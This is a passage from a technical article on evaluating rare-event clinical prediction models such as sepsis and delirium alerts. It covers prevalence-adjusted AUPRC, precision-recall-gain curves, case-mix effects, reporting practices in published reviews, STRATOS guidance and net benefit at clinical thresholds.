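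After the adjustment, prevalence can't explain the seven-point gap, so we can look for other causes. A model trained in Bern may suit Amsterdam patients less well, but a model retrained on Amsterdam data also had a precision of 38%. This suggests that the Amsterdam patients or records make the task harder. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the retrained model learned from about 4,000 patients, compared with about 41,000 for the original, and the smaller training set could have cancelled out the benefit of local data.

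### Precision-recall-gain curves

Flach and Kull proposed a different solution in 2015, which changes both axes of the precision-recall curve before taking the area. As Siblini and colleagues give the formulas,

precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision)

recall gain = (recall − π) / ((1 − π) × recall)

A random ranking has a precision gain of 0 at any prevalence, and straight lines between points on the curve are valid, as they are on the ROC curve. Some researchers therefore use the area under this curve as a prevalence-adjusted measure. But only one of the axes is free of prevalence. Substituting Bayes' rule into the first formula and simplifying both gives

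precision gain = 1 − F/R

recall gain = 1 − π/(1 − π) × (1 − R)/R

Precision gain does not depend on prevalence, but recall gain does. At 1% prevalence, a recall of 0.1 corresponds to a recall gain of 0.91, and a recall of 0.5 to a recall gain of 0.99. Recalls between 0.1 and 1 therefore take up only about a tenth of the recall-gain axis, so the area under the precision-recall-gain curve depends almost entirely on the few highest-scoring patients with the event.

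If a model's false positive rate F and recall R satisfy F = R³, the area under its precision-recall-gain curve is exactly 1 − π, where π is the prevalence. A better model, with F = R⁷, has a larger area at every prevalence, but the difference is close to zero when events are rare.

| Prevalence | Area under the gain curve if F = R³ | Area under the gain curve if F = R⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.81 |
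| 20% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.998 |

The area under the precision-recall-gain curve rises as the event becomes rarer, while AUPRC falls. At 1% prevalence, the two models differ by 0.008 on this measure and by 0.337 on AUPRC. Siblini and colleagues likewise found the measure hardly usable for extremely rare events, because precision gain and recall gain are both mostly close to 1.

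Their remedy is to use π0 instead of π in the recall gain as well. With a reference prevalence of 20%, the two models would have areas of 0.80 and 0.95 on any dataset, as long as recall and the false positive rate stayed the same. This makes the areas comparable, but gain curves still require choosing a reference prevalence.

### Choosing the reference prevalence

When two models' ROC curves cross, which one has the higher adjusted AUPRC can depend on the reference prevalence, π0. For example, the yes-or-no rule has a higher adjusted AUPRC than the F = R³ model at a π0 of 50%, but a lower one at 1%.

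Guesné and colleagues recommend using a prevalence of 50%. It's easy to remember, it doesn't require agreement on how common the event is, and it matches balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, which equals accuracy at 50% prevalence. For rare clinical events, however, the resulting figures are easy to misread. For example, the Epic model's precision in the Boston results would be 83% at 50% prevalence, although about six of every seven actual alerts were false.

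It may also change which model looks best, as Siblini and colleagues found. They used 614 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, with 30 models for each. Within each dataset, they ranked the models by AUROC, AUPRC, the area under the gain curve and the best F1 score, along with adjusted versions of the last three, and then calculated how well the rankings agreed.

On the full collection, where over 90% of datasets had a prevalence above 20%, even the two measures that agreed least had an average rank correlation of 0.81. Only four datasets had a prevalence below 1%, and many measures ranked different models first on them. On those four, measures adjusted to a prevalence of 50% agreed more with AUROC than with their own unadjusted versions. Measures adjusted to ten times the dataset's prevalence stayed much closer to their unadjusted versions.

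Four datasets are too few to say how often this happens, but the reason is clear from the formula. At 0.5% prevalence there are 199 non-events per event, so adjusting to 50% gives each false positive 1/199 of its original weight. Precision then depends on the false positive rate as it would in a balanced dataset, and AUPRC loses most of its emphasis on the highest scores. Someone who chose AUPRC for that emphasis should keep π0 close to a realistic prevalence.

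Which realistic value to use depends on the comparison. A hospital choosing between published models should use its own prevalence, because the adjusted precision then estimates the precision its staff would see. To compare results across several datasets, Moor and colleagues used the average prevalence, while Hyland and colleagues used that of the hospital where they developed the model. Siblini and colleagues suggest using the average to compare groups of patients. For a model about to go into use, they suggest the lowest prevalence the developer expects, since this shows the worst case. They also suggest that a supplier and a client could agree on π0 before signing a contract, so that a guarantee of performance doesn't depend on how common the event turns out to be.

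Evaluators should always choose the reference prevalence, π0, before they see the results. Repeating the comparison with a second value from the other end of the plausible range would show whether the ranking depends on π0.

Comparing precision fairly also requires the same recall. When the Epic model's precision in Boston is adjusted to the overall prevalence of 3.3%, it rises from 22.9% to about 59% in the youngest patients and falls from 13.7% to about 7% in the oldest. But the published rates also imply that the shared threshold caught only about a third of sepsis cases in the youngest group and two-thirds in the oldest. Part of the gap therefore arises because the threshold was, in effect, stricter for the youngest patients. Moor et al. and Hüser et al. avoid this problem by fixing recall at 80%.

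### Uncertainty after adjustment

A result's uncertainty still depends on how many true and false positives the evaluators counted, even after adjustment to a prevalence at which events are common, because the adjustment doesn't add any events to the data.

We can get an interval for precision at one threshold by calculating an interval for R/F and converting both ends to precision. In the Boston data, R/F is 5.0, with a 95% interval of about 4.7 to 5.3 if we treat hospitalizations as independent. At 7% prevalence, this gives a precision of 27%, with an interval of 26% to 28%. The interval is narrow because there were 650 true alerts and thousands of false ones.

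Adjusting to a much lower prevalence can greatly magnify small errors. Suppose a test set has 100 events and 100 non-events, and 20 of the events score above a strict threshold.

| False positives counted | Precision at 50% prevalence | Precision adjusted to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 95% | 17% |
| 3 | 87% | 6% |

Chance could easily produce any of these three counts. The difference between them hardly affects the result at a prevalence of 50%, but at 1% each false positive counts 99 times, so the adjusted precision is very uncertain. At a false positive rate of 0.2%, it would take about 5,000 non-events to observe ten false positives. A reference prevalence near the higher end of the datasets' range avoids most of this problem, although it may be further from the prevalence that matters to a particular hospital.

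For AUPRC, the bootstrap is more practical. Each resample should consist of whole patients instead of single predictions, and the analyst should recalculate s from the resample's prevalence so that every result refers to π0. Hüser and colleagues drew 100 samples of patients this way to compare subgroups, for which they also calculated an adjusted AUPRC. Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few events, with or without the adjustment.

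The spread between subsampling draws shows how much the result depends on which patients the draw left out. It is not a confidence interval, because every draw comes from the same test set, so it doesn't capture the uncertainty from having only that sample of patients. Moor and colleagues' error bars show how much results varied when the researchers trained the model five times on different splits of the data and tested it on the same patients, so they don't capture that uncertainty either.

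### Differences in case mix

Subsampling and reweighting both treat the non-events in a dataset as interchangeable. When two hospitals have different kinds of patients, matching their prevalence can make a comparison worse.

In the earlier example, adding 1,350 very healthy patients to a test set lowered prevalence from 10% to 4.3% without changing AUPRC. Adjusting the larger set back to 10% gives s = 9/22.5 = 0.4. Each false positive then counts as 0.4 of one, even though they all come from the original 900 patients without the event.

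| Test set | Prevalence | False alerts when 80 events are caught | Precision | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 461 | 15% | 0.416 |
| With very healthy patients | 4.3% | 461 | 15% | 0.416 |
| With very healthy patients, adjusted to 10% | 10% | 184 | 30% | 0.572 |

The unadjusted scores were already comparable, and the adjustment created a difference of 0.156 between identical sets of alerts. Subsampling would have the same effect because it would remove 60% of the non-events at random, leaving about 360 of the original patients and 540 of the very healthy patients. Recovering the original test set would require removing only the very healthy patients.

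The value of 0.572 is the correct AUPRC for a hospital where 10% of patients have the event and 60% of the rest are very healthy. Comparing it with the AUPRC from a hospital that has no very healthy patients would be a mistake.

The sepsis data from the Mass General Brigham hospitals show a similar error. Across all visits, recall was 82% and the false positive rate was 19%, which would give a precision of 32% at 10% prevalence. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, where prevalence was 10%, the best-balanced threshold had a precision of only about 19%, at a lower recall. The 32% estimate was too high because most of the visits without sepsis were by patients well enough to go home.

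The same problem may affect the comparison of the two Epic versions. Very short stays were common among Boston patients without sepsis. If the Michigan data contained fewer such stays, adjusting the Boston results to 7% prevalence exaggerates the advantage of version 2.

Even when matching equalizes prevalence, datasets can differ in how often the model raises alarms for patients with the outcome and for those without it. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* reports alarm rates for American and Berlin intensive care data at a recall of 80%. Patients with sepsis had nearly the same rate in both, at 0.70 alarms an hour in the American data and 0.74 in Berlin. For patients without sepsis, the rate was 0.25 in the American data and 0.55 in Berlin. Changing the proportions of the two groups would not alter these rates, so an alarm would still be weaker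 evidence of sepsis in Berlin.

Analysts who have patient-level data can reduce the problem by matching the patients before they adjust the prevalence. They can apply the same entry criteria to both datasets, for example by keeping only patients admitted through the emergency department, or compare wards with wards and intensive care with intensive care. If the groups are large enough, they can also give each kind of patient its own weight. In the example, a weight of 0 for the very healthy patients and 1 for everyone else restores the AUPRC of 0.416 at 10% prevalence. This only works for differences recorded in the data, so if a hospital's patients are sicker in ways that don't appear in its records, the model will still seem to perform worse there.

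## What published studies report and what guidance asks for

To adjust a result to another prevalence, readers need details that only the original paper can supply. Reviews of sepsis and delirium models show that papers often omit some of these details. Guidance for prediction models covers some of them, and the most detailed guidance advises against using AUPRC at all.

### How the case for AUPRC spread

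Many researchers choose AUPRC because they have read that it is better than AUROC when events are rare. McDermott and colleagues searched for this claim by hand and also used a large language model to help search more than 1.5 million arXiv preprints. They found 424 publications that make the claim.

| Support given for the claim | Publications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No citation | 167 | 39% |
| Citations only to papers that don't make the claim | 135 | 32% |
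| A citation to at least one paper that does | 122 | 29% |

The publications credit the claim to Davis and Goadrich's 2006 paper 144 times. Richardson and colleagues also blame that paper for the belief that rare events inflate AUROC. Davis and Goadrich argued that the precision-recall curve can be more informative than the ROC curve when one class is much larger, but they never wrote that the area under it is the better measure. McDermott and colleagues think this difference matters because a curve shows performance at many thresholds, while an area is a single number that researchers mostly use to choose between models.

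They also reject the argument that AUROC is misleading because it is so high. In their view, a model should be chosen by whether the score rises when the model improves in the right ways, not by how high the score is. That is correct for models tested on the same patients. But someone comparing published results from two hospitals does rely on how high the scores are, and AUPRC is then harder to use than AUROC.

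The 424 publications show how easily a claim can spread without support, but not how common it is in clinical research. McDermott and colleagues searched for papers that make the claim, and most papers on arXiv have nothing to do with medicine. Systematic reviews of one condition are better for estimating how common it is, because they start from a defined set of studies and record what each one reported.

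### What sepsis and delirium studies report

All 34 studies in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* used AUROC as their primary measure, and the prevalence of sepsis ranged from 0.15% to 50%. The average AUROC was 0.913. A model with that AUROC and normally distributed scores would have an AUPRC of about 0.91 at 50% prevalence and about 0.07 at 0.15%. A ranking of these studies by AUPRC would therefore have depended heavily on how common sepsis was in each.

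As the reviewers point out, the AUROCs are not directly comparable either, because the studies differ in patients, prediction windows and validation methods. The reviewers estimate that a similar model in a new setting could have an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.98.

Some of the 34 studies may also have reported AUPRC. The reviewers list precision among the measures they extracted, but not AUPRC. Only nine studies gave enough detail at a threshold for the reviewers to estimate a diagnostic odds ratio, which requires both recall and the false positive rate. In their assessment of bias, the reviewers marked calibration or threshold reporting as "not reported" for 23 of the 34. A hospital probably could not estimate its own number of false alerts from most of these papers.

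An older review, *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, covers 22 studies, six of which reported AUPRC. Prevalence ranged from 3.3% to 63.6%, partly because some researchers had removed patients without sepsis to balance their data. Even among the five studies that used only MIMIC-III, prevalence ranged from 7.7% to 63.6%.

Of the 22 studies, 21 stated the prevalence, but 16 gave no details of how they chose a comparison time for patients without sepsis. That choice changed AUROC by 0.14 in the earlier experiment with artificial onset times.

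The reviewers endorse AUPRC, partly because they believe that "AUROC also depends on class prevalence". That is wrong when only prevalence changes, although AUROC often varies between datasets with different event rates because their case mix also differs.

Another of their reasons is that readers can compare an AUPRC with the score of random guessing, but readers can do the same with an AUROC. The reviewers acknowledge that prevalence affects AUPRC and ask researchers to report prevalence alongside it. Moor, the review's first author, also led the five-database sepsis study, which went further than this advice by bringing every test set to a prevalence of 17%.

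Hospital models also commonly predict delirium, a state of acute confusion. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, reviewed 29 studies and tallied what they reported.

| Result reported | Studies (of 29) |
|---|---|
| AUROC on data from the original setting | 24 |
| Calibration | 15 |
| AUROC on outside data | 12 |
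| AUPRC on data from the original setting | 6 |
| Decision curve, which plots net benefit | 3 |
| AUPRC on outside data | 2 |

The reviewers could extract a clear prevalence from 20 studies, and it ranged from 1.4% to 28.4%. Six studies had an AUPRC from the original setting, but the review gives a prevalence for only three of them.

This makes some of the AUPRCs impossible to interpret. A random forest for general inpatients and a neural network for intensive care patients both had an AUROC of 0.909, but their AUPRCs were 0.60 and 0.79. Delirium occurred in 5.5% of visits in the first study, and the review doesn't give the prevalence for the second. If scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.909 gives an AUPRC of 0.51 at 5.5% prevalence and 0.78 at 23%, the share of time windows with delirium in another intensive care study in the review. A difference in prevalence could therefore explain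 the whole gap in AUPRC, or the neural network could be better at the top of its ranking.

A third model's AUPRC fell from 0.192 in its original setting to 0.118 on outside data, while its AUROC fell from 0.848 to 0.824. Without event counts, we can't tell whether the AUPRC fell because the model ranked patients less accurately, because the event rate was lower, or both.

Huang and colleagues want more studies to report AUPRC and precision, because a model with a good AUROC can still raise many false alerts where delirium is rare. Precision would address that concern directly, but an AUPRC reported without the prevalence would not.

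They also criticize how researchers choose thresholds. Few studies justified their thresholds by the staff available or the number of alerts, and at least five used the Youden index, choosing the threshold that maximizes recall minus the false positive rate.

Reviews like these show which measures studies report, but not which measure is better. The counts of six of 22 sepsis studies and six of 29 delirium studies don't establish a trend in the use of AUPRC, because the two reviews cover different conditions and used different inclusion criteria.

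### What the guidance recommends

The guidance that deals most directly with AUPRC comes from STRATOS, an international initiative on statistical methods for observational studies. On its behalf, Van Calster and colleagues compared 32 performance measures in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). They call four results essential for a model meant for medical use:

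- AUROC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit
- a plot of the predicted risks, shown separately for patients with and without the event

They judged each of the 32 measures by two criteria. The first is whether the measure is proper, meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can't score better on average than one with correct probabilities. The second is whether it measures either statistical performance alone or the value of decisions, properly accounting for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures meet both, and the F1 score meets neither.

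The group's 2024 preprint, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, rates every measure. AUPRC meets the first criterion but not the second, and is rated "Inadvisable". Van Calster and colleagues write that AUPRC "has no clear interpretation and depends on the prevalence". They also object that it leaves out true negatives and so includes an unstated judgment about how much different errors matter.

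In their preprint, Van Calster and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the partial AUROC that Richardson and colleagues prefer, because the lowest acceptable specificity depends on prevalence. They don't consider it wrong to show a ROC or precision-recall curve, but they find that it adds little to the AUROC and a measure of utility.

They think rare events get too much attention. Researchers can't tell from rarity alone which errors to weight more heavily, because rarity depends on the population and the harm from a missed case or a false alarm depends on the decision that follows. For example, false alarms for a rare event may do little harm if the response is a quick check at the bedside. This agrees with McDermott and colleagues' theorem that AUPRC favors the top of the ranking at any prevalence.

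Van Calster and colleagues argue in the preprint that the choice of threshold must rest on "medical rather than statistical arguments". They reject the Youden index, which treats recall and specificity as equally important and in effect sets the threshold at the prevalence. They report that clinicians from several countries settled on a threshold range of 5% to 40% for a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant.

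They also warn against comparing models using results from different datasets. They prefer to test competing models on the same patients and to study variation between hospitals by meta-analysis. This is stricter than prevalence-matched reporting, which accepts comparisons across datasets after adjusting for prevalence. Testing on the same patients is clearly better where possible, because it equalizes case mix as well as prevalence. But a hospital choosing between published models often has no such test, and adjusting for prevalence at least removes one known difference.

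In the preprint, Van Calster and colleagues don't ask researchers to restate AUPRC or precision at a common prevalence. The closest measure they discuss is expected cost, which adds up the costs of missed events and false alarms. They note that analysts can calculate it for a prevalence other than that of the test data. Both this calculation and prevalence-adjusted precision rely on the assumption that recall and the false positive rate stay the same at the new prevalence.

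*TRIPOD+AI statement*, published by Collins, Moons and colleagues in 2024, gives broader guidance. It updates a 2015 guideline that set "minimum reporting recommendations" for studies of prediction models. The update covers both regression and machine learning, and Van Calster and colleagues tell researchers to follow it.

Readers and reviewers can then judge a finished study with *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which has 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The questions cover the participants, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. The glossary lists the C statistic for discrimination, calibration plots for calibration and decision curves for usefulness, but has no entry for AUPRC. Moons and colleagues also refer to "often wrongly used methods to address the so called imbalance between classes", which the 2019 version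 of the tool didn't cover.

PROBAST+AI is useful here mainly because it separates bias from applicability. Under PROBAST+AI, a study that measures AUPRC correctly, but on patients unlike those at the reader's hospital, has a low risk of bias and poor applicability. A test set balanced to 50% events, or one without the patients who went home from the emergency department, raises concerns about applicability even if every calculation is right.

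Inconsistent names are a smaller obstacle. Papers call the same area AUPRC, PR-AUC or average precision. *Metrics for artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026) presents a taxonomy of 207 metrics, each with a definition and, where they apply, synonyms, formulas and numerical bounds. The taxonomy is part of ROADMAP, a project that creates machine-readable descriptions of radiology datasets and models. Software can use it to check whether a report is complete. Such a check could confirm that a paper gives an AUPRC, but not that the value is comparable with another paper's.

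### Net benefit at a clinical threshold

AUROC and AUPRC both average over many thresholds, including some that no hospital would use. Van Calster and colleagues therefore argue that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful, whether the event is rare or common. The same is true of AUPRC. A model's usefulness to a hospital depends on how it performs at the threshold where staff act.

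Net benefit measures this. It starts from the predicted risk at which acting becomes worthwhile, written t. A threshold of 10% means that clinicians would accept up to nine false alerts for each true one, so a false alert does one-ninth as much harm as a true alert does good. In general, the ratio is t/(1 − t). Net benefit is the share of all patients who are true positives, minus the share who are false positives multiplied by this ratio:

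net benefit = πR − (1 − π)F × t / (1 − t)

For the model with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, a threshold of 10% and a prevalence of 5% give

0.05 × 0.8 − 0.95 × 0.1 / 9 = 0.040 − 0.011 = +0.029

and a prevalence of 1% gives

0.01 × 0.8 − 0.99 × 0.1 / 9 = 0.008 − 0.011 = −0.003

Never raising an alert has a net benefit of 0. A model is worth considering only if its net benefit is higher than both that and the net benefit of alerting for every patient. The three hospitals, with 10,000 patients each, compare as follows.

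| Prevalence | True alerts | False alerts | True alerts minus one-ninth of false alerts | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of alerting for everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 1,511 | +0.151 | +0.111 |
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 294 | +0.029 | −0.056 |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | −30 | −0.003 | −0.100 |

The AUROC is the same in all three hospitals. Using the model in the second is as good as finding 294 of the 500 events with no false alerts, but the third would do better with the alerts switched off.

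Net benefit is positive exactly when precision is above the threshold, which is 10% here. It is therefore positive in the second hospital, where precision is 30%, and negative in the third, where precision is 7.5%. For this model, precision equals the threshold at a prevalence of about 1.4%.

A negative net benefit doesn't prove the ranking is useless. If the predicted risks were accurate, more than 10% of patients with a predicted risk above 10% would have the event. In the third hospital only 7.5% of them do, so the model overestimates their risk. Van Calster and colleagues warn that poor calibration around the threshold can make a model harmful in this way.

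Recalibration, which corrects the predicted risks without changing their order, can help if the model's highest scores are selective enough. If the F = R³ model gives accurate risks at 1% prevalence, a threshold of 10% catches about 17 of the 100 events and raises 52 false alerts, for a net benefit of +0.001. The net benefit is positive because the model flags only the few patients whose risk is above 10%. The yes-or-no rule gives the same score to everyone it flags, so recalibrating it for the third hospital would leave nobody above the threshold.

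The ovarian tumour model shows that AUROC and AUPRC can't detect this kind of error. Among 894 women, 23% more tumours were malignant than the model predicted. Recalibration left the AUROC at 0.911 and the AUPRC at 0.895, but at a threshold of 10% it raised recall from 95% to 98% and lowered precision from 72% to 61%. Net benefit rose only from 0.443 to 0.444. Because nearly half the tumours were malignant, treating all of them as malignant would have a net benefit of about 0.428, so even a model with an AUROC of 0.91 adds little at this threshold.

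Net benefit also depends on prevalence, which is its maximum possible value. Some analysts divide net benefit by prevalence so that the maximum is always 1. Van Calster and colleagues write that this makes it easier to compare validation studies of a model when prevalence differs between them, but that decision scientists object to losing the effect of prevalence.

The division doesn't remove that effect. With the same recall, false positive rate and threshold, the standardized values in the three hospitals are 0.76, 0.59 and −0.30. This is appropriate when a hospital is deciding whether to use a model, because that decision depends on how common the event is. But comparing two models tested in different places requires adjusting net benefit to a common prevalence, as it does for precision.

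Standardized net benefit also weakens the objection that AUPRC ignores true negatives. Adding very healthy patients who never trigger an alert leaves AUPRC unchanged, but it also leaves standardized net benefit unchanged, because that measure depends only on true alerts, false alerts and the number of events. The better objection is that AUPRC weights errors by their place in the ranking, whereas net benefit weights them by a ratio of harms that clinicians can discuss and change.

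That ratio is also the main difficulty, particularly for models that score patients repeatedly. In the Boston evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, precision was 14.5% per hospitalization and 4% in the hourly analysis. If clinicians accept nine false alerts for each true one, net benefit is about +0.007 per hospitalization and negative in the hourly analysis. They might accept far more than nine if each alert required only a brief look at the chart. The threshold therefore has to be set for the same unit, hospitalization or hourly score, that is used to count alerts. Net benefit also assumes that every false alert does equal harm, although the hundredth in a shift may do more harm than the first if staff have stopped paying attention.

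For these reasons, a range of thresholds is more informative than one. A decision curve plots net benefit over the range that clinicians consider reasonable, alongside the net benefit of treating every patient and of treating none. Huang and colleagues suggest also reporting how many patients the model would flag, how many of those alerts would be false, how many events it would miss and how much work the alerts would create.

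### What to report for a rare-event model

The table below labels STRATOS's group recommendations "Official" and advice from individual authors "Proposal". The STRATOS recommendations were published as a Viewpoint and are not binding.

The table includes the precision-recall curve despite the STRATOS verdict on AUPRC, because readers can use the curve to recalculate precision for their own prevalence. A small table of recall and precision at several thresholds, like the one Zeng and colleagues published for their COPD model, would work as well as a plot.

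| What to report | Reason | Source and status |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of events and non-events, and the prevalence | They give the chance baseline of AUPRC and show how uncertain recall and the false positive rate are | Proposal: *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* asks for prevalence. Official: the STRATOS preprint stresses having enough events |
| Unit of prediction, horizon, and comparison time for patients without the event | Each can change prevalence, AUROC or both | Proposal: *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* asks for the horizon and comparison time; Tuttle and colleagues show the effect of the unit |
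| AUROC and the ROC curve, with the baseline of 0.5 | They describe the ranking in a way that prevalence alone doesn't change | Official for AUROC: the STRATOS paper. The preprint treats the curve as optional |
| AUPRC and the precision-recall curve, with prevalence as the baseline | The curve shows precision among the highest scores and allows recalculation | Proposal: McDermott and colleagues accept reporting both areas; Huang and colleagues ask for AUPRC. The STRATOS preprint advises against AUPRC and treats the curve as optional |
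| Precision at a stated recall, with the numbers of alerts, false alerts and missed events | Staff can judge the workload, and readers can compare models at equal recall | Proposal: Huang and colleagues for the numbers; Moor and colleagues and Hüser and colleagues fix recall at 80% |
| Precision and AUPRC at a reference prevalence, beside the unadjusted values | The adjusted values remove the effect of prevalence if case mix is similar, and the unadjusted ones describe the hospital studied | Proposal: Siblini and colleagues; Hyland and colleagues applied it to precision |
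| 95% intervals | Rare events leave few cases to count | Official: the STRATOS preprint, except for net benefit. Proposal: Boyd, Eng and Page give a formula for AUPRC |
| Predicted risks plotted separately for patients with and without the event | Differences between hospitals in these plots point to a case-mix shift or a difference in the records | Official: the STRATOS paper |
| Calibration plot | AUROC and AUPRC don't show whether the predicted risks are accurate | Official: the STRATOS paper |
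| Net benefit over a range of clinically chosen thresholds | It shows whether using the model is better than alerting for nobody or for everybody | Official: the STRATOS paper |
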